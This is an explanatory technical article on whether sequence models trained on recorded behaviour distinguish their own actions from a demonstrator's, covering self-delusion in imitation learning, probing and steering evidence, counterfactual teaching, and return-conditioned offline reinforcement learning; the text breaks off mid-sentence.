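# Do sequence models trained on others' behaviour represent whose actions they are taking?

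## Learning to act from records of other agents

A sequence model is a neural network that predicts the next item in a series, such as a word, a chess move or a motor command for a robot arm, from the items before it. Many AI systems that act began as sequence models trained on records of behaviour. People wrote the text, played the games or guided the arm, and the network learned to predict what they did next. The agent whose behaviour is recorded is called the demonstrator. After training, an engineer can have the system carry out the network's predictions, so that a prediction of what the demonstrator would do becomes the system's own action. It is not obvious whether anything inside the network represents this change.

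### Predicting the next item

During training the network reads a record up to some point and outputs a probability for every possible next item. The training program looks up the item that in fact came next and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it:

loss = −log p(next item | all items so far)

The loss is 0.69 if the network gave the move that was played a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset, called the cross-entropy. The average never reaches zero because people choose different moves in the same position, and the best a predictor can do is match each move's probability to how often people choose it. The loss doesn't depend on how good a move is, so the best predictor gives a high probability to a blunder that most players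 make.

Predicting the next action does, however, reward inference about things the record leaves out. If strong and weak players move differently, a network that can infer a player's strength from the first twenty moves will predict the twenty-first better. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations* that when hidden variables govern a sequence, the best predictions are those of a Bayesian reasoner who updates beliefs about those variables along the way. A demonstrator's goal, skill and private knowledge are hidden variables of this kind, referred to here as "hidden context".

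Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small networks on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The networks received only the notation, one character at a time (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on), with no rules and no picture of a board. Karvonen then tested them against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly 1300 on the Elo scale of playing strength. The larger network produced legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64%, counting a draw as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so recitation does not explain this result.

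Using a predictor of other people's moves as a player is a case of behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Behavioural cloning trains a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, to maximise the average of log π(a | s) over an expert's recorded actions. This is the next-item loss applied only to actions. Its best-known weakness, as *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) explains, is that the learner trains on situations the expert got into but has to act in situations it gets itself into. A cloned driver that drifts towards the verge has no recordings of anyone recovering from there, so one small error makes the next more likely. One remedy is to ask the expert to label the right action in the situations the learner reached. This supplies the missing data, but a cloned driver with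 plenty of recordings from the verge could still fail to represent that its own steering put the car there.

Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed record, but one that includes rewards. The policy that produced the record, called the behaviour policy, may be a mixture of good and bad ones. The learner has to find a policy that earns as much total reward as possible, which may mean departing from anything in the data. Because it cannot try actions out, no bad result corrects it if it overrates an action that nobody in the record took. Chen, Ganguly and colleagues describe several families of methods that deal with this by keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. Some methods, such as the one introduced in *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), turn the task back into next-item prediction, with the desired reward included in the input. In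 all these cases, the trained system's behaviour still depends a good deal on whoever generated the data.

### When outputs return as inputs

Every move in Karvonen's training data came from players other than the network. When the network plays Stockfish, it samples a move, the surrounding program appends that move to the notation, and the network processes the longer record before choosing again. By the twentieth turn, about half of the record is the network's own output. The notation looks the same as it did in training, and no character in it marks the source of each move.

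Language models trained only to predict text are in the same position. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes this first stage of training as one where a model's outputs never affect its later inputs, so it has no incentive to model their consequences or to recognise its own text. Once the model is in use, each word it generates becomes part of its input. Researchers call text on-policy if the model's own policy produced it and off-policy if it came from any other source. The difference matters for inference because an expert's action is evidence of what the expert knew, whereas an action the model has just sampled provides no such evidence.

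For most language models now in use, developers start with a base model, which is trained only to predict the next word. They then train it further to respond as an assistant, sometimes on text it generated itself. A result about a base model therefore may not hold for the post-trained model.

### Four questions about whose action it is

Asking whether a model represents "whose actions it is taking" runs together several questions:

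- **Participant.** Who is acting at this point in the record: White or Black, the user or the assistant?
- **Individual.** Which particular person or system is that? Two players can both have the white pieces and have quite different habits.
- **Competence.** How good is this actor at what it is doing?
- **Own output.** Did the model that is now reading the record produce this action?

Training puts very unequal pressure on a model to represent different facts about who is acting. A chess network that lost track of whose turn it was could hardly make a legal move. Estimating competence lowers the loss wherever players of different strength choose differently, and recognising individuals lowers it too if the same people appear often enough in the data and have habits worth learning. There is no pressure to represent whether an action is the model's own output, because the answer is "no" for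 every item in the dataset, and a signal that never varies cannot improve a prediction.

So a network could carry accurate information about participant, individual and competence but none about its own output. When playing White, it might represent that White is to move and that White plays like an average club member who likes quiet openings, but process its own last ten moves just as it would a stranger's. It could still play decent chess, and nothing would look wrong from outside.

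A model may find it harder to distinguish its own output from other text as its predictions improve. If it matched its training data perfectly, text sampled from it would have the same statistics as the data, and the words alone could not reveal their source. Actual models fall short of this, and their text tends to differ from human text, for instance in how well the model predicts it. Training could therefore produce a signal that separates the two as a by-product, without requiring one. Experiments are needed to determine whether this signal exists and whether anything in the model depends on it.

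### Three grades of evidence

Experiments on what a model represents can show that a property is decodable from the model's internal activity, that changing this activity changes the model's behaviour, or that the model can report the property in words. Each kind of result leaves questions open that the others might answer.

Researchers decode a property of a network's input by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the network's activations. Activations are the numbers each layer computes as the network processes an input. Researchers collect them for many inputs, label each input with the property, and train the probe to predict the label while keeping the network frozen. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are the weights the probe learns, and softmax turns the weighted sums into probabilities. Karvonen's networks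 have 512 activations per layer, and a linear probe on the larger network distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy.

That number means little without a comparison. Karvonen ran the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights, which had learned nothing about chess, and got 69.3%. The comparison matters even more in an earlier version of the test, where the probe had to estimate the player's exact rating. It missed by 150 points on average, while the probe on the random network missed by only 215. Most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor guess was close.

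A probe can score above chance on a network with random weights because the layers scramble the input without erasing it, and the probe is trained to find what remains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports probes trained on each layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, to detect whether a film review is positive. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 copies of the network with random weights. The paper's title refers to a brain scan in which standard statistics found a response to photographs in a dead fish.

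A different control tests the probe rather than the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave probes a second task with randomly assigned labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. Belinkov (2021) recounts in *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

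Even a well-controlled probe can detect a feature that merely correlates with the intended one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true but did badly on negated statements, probably because they had detected a feature that merely correlated with truth in the original examples. Similarly, a skill probe could be detecting a player's choice of opening. Activations can also contain information that doesn't affect anything downstream. Belinkov describes work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the network had learned.

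Failed probes are no easier to interpret than successful ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent. For example, early linear probes could not recover the board from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Later researchers succeeded by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Papers in this line of work call these labels "mine" and "yours", which can mislead, because "mine" refers to whichever player is about to move. The label therefore answers the participant question but has no bearing on whether the network represents a move as its own output.

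Steering tests whether the activity a probe has found affects the network's output. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction d to the activations x while the network runs, so that x becomes x + αd, and observes the output. Karvonen obtained a skill direction by subtracting average activations in 2,000 games between weak players from those in 2,000 games between strong ones. Subtracting this direction from the larger network's activations cut its score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. The drop alone is weak evidence, since almost any damage makes a player worse, although over 98% of moves stayed legal. Adding the direction gave stronger evidence, because damage wouldn't explain an improvement. The score rose only to 72.3% in ordinary games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with twenty random moves.

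Decoding and steering can also give different results in language models. G. and Lindsey could easily decode from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, how uncertain it was about its next word, but steering along the directions they had found for this uncertainty barely changed it. Steering a related representation, of how surprising the latest word had been, did change the uncertainty, a difference that probes alone would not have shown.

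Steering experiments should be compared with a push of equal size in a random direction, because a large enough push in any direction will change behaviour somehow. Steering can also alter more than its target. When Karvonen deleted a pawn from the chess network's internal board, the other pawns became less distinct. A successful push shows that the activity can affect behaviour, but the network may normally reach the same output another way. Null results are also ambiguous. If two components each copy the input and the output switches on when either is on, disabling one of them changes nothing, though both take part in the computation.

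These two grades have a counterpart in philosophy. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out criteria from Harding (2023), under which a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the model uses that information. For example, if someone edits the pattern for "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is". Harding also requires that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property, which probing studies seldom test. By this requirement, an estimate of a player's skill that can be wrong is a better candidate for a representation of skill than a number that only correlates with skill.

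Self-report is available only for models that produce language, which excludes Karvonen's networks, whose 32-character vocabulary covers only chess notation. It is also the easiest evidence to over-read, because language models learn from text full of people describing their own minds and can reproduce such descriptions whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires more than accuracy, since a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer may only be repeating what it learned in training. The report must also depend causally on the state it describes, this dependence must run inside the network and not through the model reading its earlier answers, and the model must register the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey could test the last condition only indirectly.

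To test whether a model's reports causally depend on its internal states, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the right layer and strength. This shows that some reports have a basis in internal states, but the rate is far too low to trust any particular report. The absence of a report is even weaker evidence, since a model may have and use information that it never reports.

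The own-output question needs particular care because the grades can be independent of each other within a single model. G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct makes more confident predictions when it reads its own text, an effect they trace partly to the surprise representation. The same model can say, when asked, whether someone else wrote the opening of its answer. But when G. and Lindsey altered the activity behind that judgement, the part of the change within the surprise and uncertainty representations had no effect, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. The mechanism that produces the stated judgement is therefore separate from at least this part of what shapes the model's predictions.

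## Why a model's own action is not evidence about the demonstrator

A chess network can treat its own moves as if someone else had made them without much harm, largely because the notation gives it the whole position. Doing the same causes serious errors when the demonstrator knew something that the record leaves out, because the network then infers the missing fact from actions it chose without access to it. Ortega and colleagues make this argument with a game small enough to work through by hand, and a lot of later work either extends their account or tries to avoid the problem.

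### Observing an action and setting it

The argument relies on a distinction in the theory of causation between observing a variable and setting it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Judea Pearl's example of a farmer's sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, so a farmer who finds that it ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and therefore about the rain. The farmer learns nothing about either by deciding to run it for ten minutes, because the season did not influence that choice.

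The first farmer should condition on the ten minutes, which means treating them as evidence about whatever normally causes them. The second farmer has intervened, and the notation for that is do(d), where d is the duration. With t for the season, r for the rain and s for the slipperiness, the probabilities are

as observed: p(t) p(d | t) p(r | t) p(s | d, r)

after do(d): p(t) p(r | t) p(s | d, r)

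The intervention deletes one factor, p(d | t), which describes how the season normally influences the sprinkler. Choosing the right factor to delete requires knowing that the season influences the sprinkler and not the reverse, which the data alone do not establish. Kaddour and colleagues give a second diagram in which slipperiness comes first and rain and sprinkler follow from it. This diagram makes no causal sense, but it implies the same statistical independencies as the first.

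### The prize and the frog

The game has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert learns where the prize is and opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. That knowledge is the hidden context, written θ, which is 1 if the prize is in box 1 and 2 if it is in box 2.

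A model trained on enough of these recordings predicts them as well as anyone could without seeing θ. It gives each box a probability of one half. After the expert opens a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, which is justified because the expert's choice reveals θ.

Suppose the model now plays the game itself and nobody tells it where the prize is. It samples a box from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and the record then shows, say, box 1. Conditioning on that entry gives

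P(prize | a = 1) = Σ P(θ | a = 1) P(prize | θ, a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

where the sum runs over the two values of θ. Box 2 would give the same answer. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it opens, and half the time it finds a frog. A coin toss can't depend on where the prize is, so the correct calculation leaves the probabilities of θ where they started:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ P(θ) P(prize | θ, a = 1) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

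Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. The first answer is right as a prediction about the expert, and is wrong here only because the expert did not choose the box.

In a single round the mistake costs nothing, because the model has already made its choice. It starts to matter when a further choice follows. After an action a and an observation o, the two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

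intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total gives probabilities. The formulas differ only by the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would take this action if θ were true. This factor is informative when the demonstrator acted, but it should drop out when the model acted without access to θ, because the model's choice was then equally probable under every θ. Both formulas keep the last factor, so a model that intervenes still learns from the results of its action.

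The paper includes a parallel from neuroscience. When the brain issues a motor command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then distinguish self-produced sensations from external ones. Neuroscientists have proposed that this is why people can't tickle themselves. A plain next-item predictor has no equivalent of this copy.

### One pull of a five-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different rates. In the version that Ortega and colleagues use, the best of five arms pays with probability 0.75 and the other four with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. The recordings include the expert's pulls and the payouts, but not which arm is best.

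A model that has learned all of this takes over, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The table compares the two updates.

| | Arm 3 is best | Any one other arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expert would pull arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Arm 3 pays nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product when conditioning | 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030 | 0.20 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 |
| Probability after conditioning | 0.030 / 0.090 = 0.33 | 0.17 |
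| Product when intervening | 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Probability after intervening | 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.08 | 0.23 |

The totals include the second column four times, once for each of the other arms. Losing on arm 3 has raised the conditioning model's probability that arm 3 is best.

The model chooses its next pull by imitating an expert, but it is uncertain what the expert knows. If it assigns probability p to arm 3 being the best, it pulls arm 3 with probability 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p). This probability is 0.27 when the model conditions on its own earlier pulls and 0.14 when it treats them as interventions.

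The gap between conditioning and intervention widens with each failed pull. Under conditioning, a pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any rival by six (0.6 over 0.1), and an empty payout divides them by only three, so each failed pull doubles the odds. A second failed pull raises the model's probability for arm 3 to 0.50, and a third raises it to 0.67. Under intervention, the same three failures would lower it to less than 0.01.

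In sample runs of twenty pulls where arm 1 was the best, the conditioning model pulled arm 3 nineteen times in one run, although that arm paid out only five times. It settled on arm 2 in another run and found arm 1 in the third. The intervening model tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three of its runs.

Those runs use the exact formulas, and a trained network might learn something else. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, checked this by training recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, on expert play of the same bandit. They generated new demonstrations for every update, so the results were not due to a shortage of data. The networks' predictions closely matched the conditioning formula, both on the expert's records and when the networks chose the pulls themselves.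 In the second case, they did much worse than the expert. Successful ordinary training thus produces the deluded policy, because the best prediction of the demonstrator includes the factor P(a | θ).

### Latching

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied how the error develops over long runs. They write c for the hidden context, h for the history so far, s for the situation at each step, π_E for the expert's policy and T for the probability of what the world does next. Leaving out a starting term that is the same in both, the two posteriors are

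off-policy: p(c | h) ∝ p(c) × product over past steps of π_E(a | c, s) T(next s | s, a, c)

on-policy: p(c | h) ∝ p(c) × product over past steps of T(next s | s, a, c)

These are the same conditioning and intervening updates, extended over many steps. The off-policy formula would fit if the expert had taken every action so far and were only now handing over control. In fact, the learner has been acting all along, so the on-policy formula fits.

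Their bandit has adjustable settings for how often the expert pulls a wrong arm and how often the feedback is reversed. They ran each learner on five arms for 2,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 trials. The on-policy learner came to match the expert except at exactly 50% reversal, where the feedback carries no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert at some settings and failed at others, with sharp boundaries between them that the paper calls phase transitions. Where it failed, it picked its first arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in one episode out of five even after 2,000 steps of feedback. This repetition of early actions is called latching. Both learners were exact formulas, not trained networks, so the sharp boundaries are a result about ideal conditioning.

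The odds from the worked example suggest why the boundaries are sharp. Each repeated pull multiplies the odds that an arm is best by one factor for the choice and another for the payout. If the choice outweighs the payout on average, the model's confidence in the arm grows towards certainty with repeated pulls. Otherwise its confidence falls. A small change in either setting can determine which happens. For example, if the best arm paid with probability 0.95 and the others with 0.05, a failed pull would divide the odds by 19. This would more than cancel the factor of six for the choice, and the model would switch to another arm.

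A more skilful expert can also leave an off-policy learner worse off. Swamy and colleagues found that this learner coped with noisier feedback when the expert made more mistakes. A careless expert's choices are weaker evidence about the best arm, so a learner that wrongly relies on them is misled less.

They connect latching to reports going back to 2006 of self-driving systems that repeat their previous steering, braking or acceleration when given a history of past actions. The similarity is suggestive, but the repetition could have another cause. Vuorio and colleagues note that imitators can also fail when nothing is hidden, by relying on a feature that accompanies the expert's decisions without causing them. The previous steering angle could easily be such a feature.

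Swamy and colleagues ran a more controlled test with simulated running robots. In one task, the expert knew a target speed, while the learner received only a signal of whether it was running too fast or too slow. Some learners received only the current situation, and others also received the last five steps. The extra history should in principle have helped the learner work out the target, but it made behavioural cloning worse on average. It caused no sharp decline in learners that had trained with an expert correcting them. The comparison rests on four training runs per method, but the worse result is hard to explain by a lack of information alone, since the learner with more information did worse.

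### Letting the expert label the learner's situations

Ortega and colleagues propose having the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden context watches. At each step, the model computes its probabilities, samples an action and carries it out. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the training program computes the loss on the expert's action. Only the model's action goes into the history. They call this counterfactual teaching because the expert's action is used as the label but never carried out. The training program must also treat the sampled action as a fixed input, without backpropagating through it.

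The bandit shows why this works. In the recorded demonstrations where the expert first pulled arm 3 and won nothing, the expert pulls arm 3 again 27% of the time, because arm 3 was quite often the best arm. In the training episodes where the model pulled arm 3 blindly and won nothing, arm 3 is the best only 8% of the time, and the expert recommends it 14% of the time. The histories look identical and the loss is the same, but a network trained on the demonstrations learns to condition on past actions, while one trained on the model's own episodes learns to treat them as interventions. Appendix A of the paper proves that, in general, the loss is lowest when the model's predictions equal the expert's action probabilities given do(past actions) and the past observations.

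A network trained entirely in this way can behave correctly without representing which actions are its own. The learner took every past action in its training histories, so the network can use position alone to discount those actions as evidence. It needs to distinguish its own actions from others' only when a history contains both. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a text in which a user writes the first word, a language model writes the second, and the user writes the third. To predict the fourth word correctly, the model must treat the second as an intervention and the other two as evidence. If it receives only the three words, it can't tell which are which. Marking each item as observed or set would also increase the number of possible histories, from 8 to 64 for three two-valued items.

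The procedure closely resembles DAgger (dataset aggregation), an older algorithm that uses expert labels to correct drift in driving policies and other models trained by imitation. Better prediction and more varied data can also reduce drift, but self-delusion does not shrink as the model becomes more capable or sees more demonstrations.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related guarantee for on-policy learners, which are trained on their own histories. In the long run, such a learner's average shortfall from the expert depends on its eventual error multiplied by the loss incurred in recovering from a mistake. The corresponding bound for behavioural cloning adds up the errors over the whole episode, and on some problems the shortfall is that large. The on-policy learner can match the expert only if its history eventually reveals the context and it can recover from its early mistakes.

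Labels also can't give the learner knowledge that it has no way to infer. On-policy self-distillation, a recent language-model method that works much like DAgger, has this limit. One copy of a model, the student, writes a solution to a mathematics problem. Another copy, the teacher, also sees a reference solution and gives its own probabilities for each next word of the student's text. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that the student can do no better than match the teacher's average prediction over all the reference solutions that might apply. The teacher's predictions depend on which solution it saw, and training can't remove the loss this causes.

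They measured the teacher's advantage by cutting off a small model's attempts partway and having the teacher and the student continue them. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the teacher reached the right one in 77% of continuations and the student in 37%. When the original had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's extra knowledge thus matters most where the student can't reproduce it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, describes experiments in which such extra information lowered the performance of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped instruction-tuned models.

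### What recordings alone can't settle

Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who stays available, but most of the human text and behaviour that models learn from comes from people nobody can consult. A fixed set of demonstrations can't replace the expert. After the training program scores the model's prediction of the expert's first action against the recording, the model samples an action of its own. If that action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Ortega and colleagues point out that switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because the demonstrator in that recording may have been acting under a different θ. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have the same problem.

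The obstacle in the prize game lies in the data, because a different game could produce the same recordings. In this second game, a host secretly puts the prize in whichever box the player picks. The recordings would be indistinguishable from the expert's, with each box opened half the time and a prize always inside. But the model would be right to expect a prize whichever box it opened, because its action causes θ. A learner therefore cannot tell from the recordings, however many it has, which of the two games it is about to play.

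*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, notes that demonstrations usually contain unobserved confounders when the imitator can't see everything the expert saw. A confounder is a common cause of two things, here the expert's action and what follows it. Researchers have worked around this problem by adding assumptions or by letting the learner act.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can suffice under strong assumptions. The hidden context must stay fixed within each recording, and the expert must repeatedly take every action in every situation. With unlimited recordings of unlimited length, a learner can then estimate, for each recording, how the world responded and, separately, how the expert behaved. When the learner acts, it uses only the world's responses to judge which recording its own situation resembles, and then copies the expert in that recording.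 The bandit meets these conditions because the expert tries even bad arms a tenth of the time, but the prize game doesn't because the expert never opens the box with the frog.

In their practical method, the learner explores while an inference network learns to estimate the hidden context. The learner doesn't know the context, so its actions carry no information about it, and the network has to rely on how the environment responds. They then apply the network to the expert's recordings and train a policy to imitate the expert given the estimated context. In the bandit, the result closely matched the intervening formula. In three simulated control tasks it clearly beat plain cloning, and in two of them it matched DAgger. One task was a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, and only the expert knew whether they were. The method doesn't need an expert available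 to query, but it needs an environment in which the learner can safely explore.

Further training on a model's own actions can also work if the data include the real results. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, retrained a small transformer on its own attempts at a lock-opening game, marking the attempts that had failed. Their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18 with no expert involved. The marking is essential. Ortega and colleagues argue that adding a language model's output to the training text without the real results would only reinforce its delusions in the next model.

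More recently, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, work from fixed demonstrations and separate what only the expert sees from noise that nobody sees. In their example, airline staff set ticket prices using knowledge of seasonal demand that is missing from the data, while fluctuating operating costs that the staff don't know about also affect the prices. The method predicts the present from a history that ends several steps earlier, assuming that noise from that long ago is unrelated to current noise. It also assumes that the noise adds to the expert's action. It did better than earlier methods in a simulation of ticket pricing and in three simulated robot tasks, but its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer.

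The method handles the noise more completely than it handles self-delusion. Its target policy averages the expert's action over the hidden knowledge the expert might have, given a history that includes past actions. Its performance guarantee weakens when the expert's history leaves this knowledge uncertain, which is when a learner's own early guesses could mislead it.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, give the learner the missing causal knowledge as a diagram of what influences what. In one of their tasks, a simulated ant robot walks through a maze in a wind that also disturbs its compass. A naive imitator learns that the expert turns when the compass gives a certain reading, and it walks into walls when the wind changes. A learner with the diagram can work out that it should ignore the compass. The new methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success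 rate across the tasks, while methods without causal knowledge failed to learn useful behaviour. The researchers could draw the diagram because they built the environments. Nobody has such a diagram for the human knowledge behind a large collection of text, where even the list of hidden variables is unknown.

### When the distinction makes no difference

If the record contains everything the demonstrator relied on, conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same answer. In the prize game, a model that is given θ opens the right box and predicts a prize, and its own action adds no information about θ. A detailed observation can have the same effect without including θ itself. For example, if a robot's camera shows the object it has to pick up, there is little left to infer from the robot's own movements.

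Later observations can also close the gap if they are informative enough. Vuorio and colleagues compare two sources of evidence about the context, the expert's choices and the world's responses. If most of the evidence comes from the responses, the two policies will be close. Delusion is worst when the expert is consistent and the world is noisy, or when the context always affects the expert's choices but only occasionally shows in the world's responses. For a language model, those responses are mostly words that other people supply. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that accepts a customer's correction about the menu and then returns to its original claim. They suggest that the two kinds of prediction can diverge widely when the supplied words leave the hidden facts ambiguous.

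Hidden context also does no harm if it affects only the demonstrator's actions and not how the world responds to them. For example, a model that writes "favourite" after "colour" is using its own output as evidence that the author is British. Its samples contain the same mixture of consistently British and consistently American texts as the training data. Dropping the factor P(a | θ) would make the spelling inconsistent, because with no outside evidence about the author, the model would draw each spelling independently from the mixture.

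*PAST* (2026) contains an extreme example, in a proof about self-distillation. The task is to write a string of zeros and ones in which all the digits are the same. The teacher privately sees one random digit and writes it at every position, so it always succeeds. The student tosses a coin for each digit. If the teacher labels the string the student is writing, its labels are equally likely to be zeros and ones whatever the student has written so far, so the student learns nothing. With ten digits, it will succeed about once in 500 attempts. A student cloned from the teacher's own finished strings would instead learn to repeat whatever digit it wrote first. This is the same behaviour as latching, and here it would succeed every time.

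Human text contains both kinds of hidden context. A model writing a biography can choose the author's style in the opening sentences and is right to keep to it. But if the model guesses the subject's date of birth in the first paragraph, that guess is not evidence of the real date when it writes the second.

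## Whose policy an offline reinforcement learning model follows

In the bandit and the prize game, the aim was only to imitate. In offline reinforcement learning, the aim is to do better than the recorded agents, so the trained system's policy should differ from the behaviour policy. Some training methods clearly distinguish the two policies, while others barely do.

### Penalising distance from the behaviour policy

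Value-based methods train a function Q(s, a) to estimate the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in situation s and keeps to its own policy afterwards. Call that policy π and the behaviour policy μ. If π picks a single action π(s) in each situation, a typical objective for training it is

maximise, on average over recorded situations: Q(s, π(s)) − α D(π, μ)

where D measures how far apart the policies are in situation s, and α sets the cost of that distance. The penalty discourages actions with few or no recordings, which Q may overrate. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the Decision Transformer, note that most value-based methods either constrain actions like this or make Q pessimistic.

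The objective has separate terms for π and μ, and an implementation may even train a second network to imitate μ. But the finished policy network only has to output π's actions. A version of the objective in which π assigns probabilities, and D is a standard measure called the KL divergence, has an exact solution:

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that many reinforcement learning methods reweight actions exponentially in this way. Suppose μ goes left 90% of the time, Q is 1 for left and 2 for right, and α is 1. Then π goes left 77% of the time. It would also do so if μ went left half the time and Q were 1.2 higher for left than for right. Since π doesn't determine μ, a network can learn to go left 77% of the time without storing μ and Q separately. It might store them anyway, but the training equation isn't evidence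 that it does.

Q also depends on the system's own policy, π, through its training target. The target for Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus Q(s′, π(s′)), where s′ is the next situation, so Q estimates the value of taking action a and then letting π choose the later actions. This allows value-based methods to combine recordings. Suppose one demonstrator reached a crossroads and then got lost, and another started elsewhere but went from the same crossroads to the goal. The learner can join the first demonstrator's route to the crossroads with the second's route from there to the goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as value passing backwards through the shared situation.

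### Asking for a return

The Decision Transformer has no Q and no penalty. It reads each recorded episode as a sequence of three kinds of item:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here R is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The training program can calculate it because the recorded episode is over. The network learns to predict only the actions. When the model is used, nobody knows the future return, so an operator enters a target, such as an expert's score, and the program subtracts each reward from that target as it arrives.

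The network therefore predicts what the demonstrators did in the same situation in episodes that went on to earn the target return. Chen and colleagues describe the target as a way to specify the expertise of the policy. The effect is clearest in datasets with two demonstrators, where half the data come from an expert policy and half from one that scores about a third as much. On a simulated walking robot, plain behavioural cloning scored 36.6 on a scale where the expert scores 100, and the Decision Transformer scored 108.1. On a hopping robot, the scores were 79.6 and 107.6. Chen and colleagues also cloned only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, and the Decision Transformer was competitive with the best of these on most tasks. The model can evidently pick out one part of a mixed dataset after training on all of it.

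This selection doesn't require a representation of the demonstrator, since the return is an input and the network can map the return and situation directly to an action. Such a mapping wouldn't distinguish between two demonstrators with equal scores but different habits. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that only the current return-to-go is needed, and that including earlier ones lowers performance.

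The target return is also an unreliable way to control the model. According to *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), the return a Decision Transformer achieves does not match the target. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that setting the target too high or too low harms performance, but that users generally start with one above the theoretical maximum. No demonstrator achieved such a return, so the network's response depends on how it extrapolates.

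### When a high return was luck

A high return can come from good decisions or good luck, and a return-conditioned model copies both kinds of episode. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show this with an example in which the demonstrator picks equally often among three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The second also gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average reward down to −2.5. The third is another gamble that loses on average.

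Suppose the operator asks for a return of 1 and the other gamble never pays exactly that. By Bayes' rule,

P(gamble | return 1) = (⅓ × ½) / (⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × 1) = ⅓

average return = ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17

The model gambles a third of the time, although the safe action guarantees the requested return. More data won't help, because the model is correctly predicting what demonstrators did in episodes that returned 1. The gambles in those episodes all succeeded, but a model that copies the choice to gamble can't control the result.

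In tests, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 on this task at its best target. Conservative Q-Learning, a value-based method with a pessimistic Q, got the full 1.0. Paster and colleagues also prove a general condition. A model trained this way can reliably achieve a target only if

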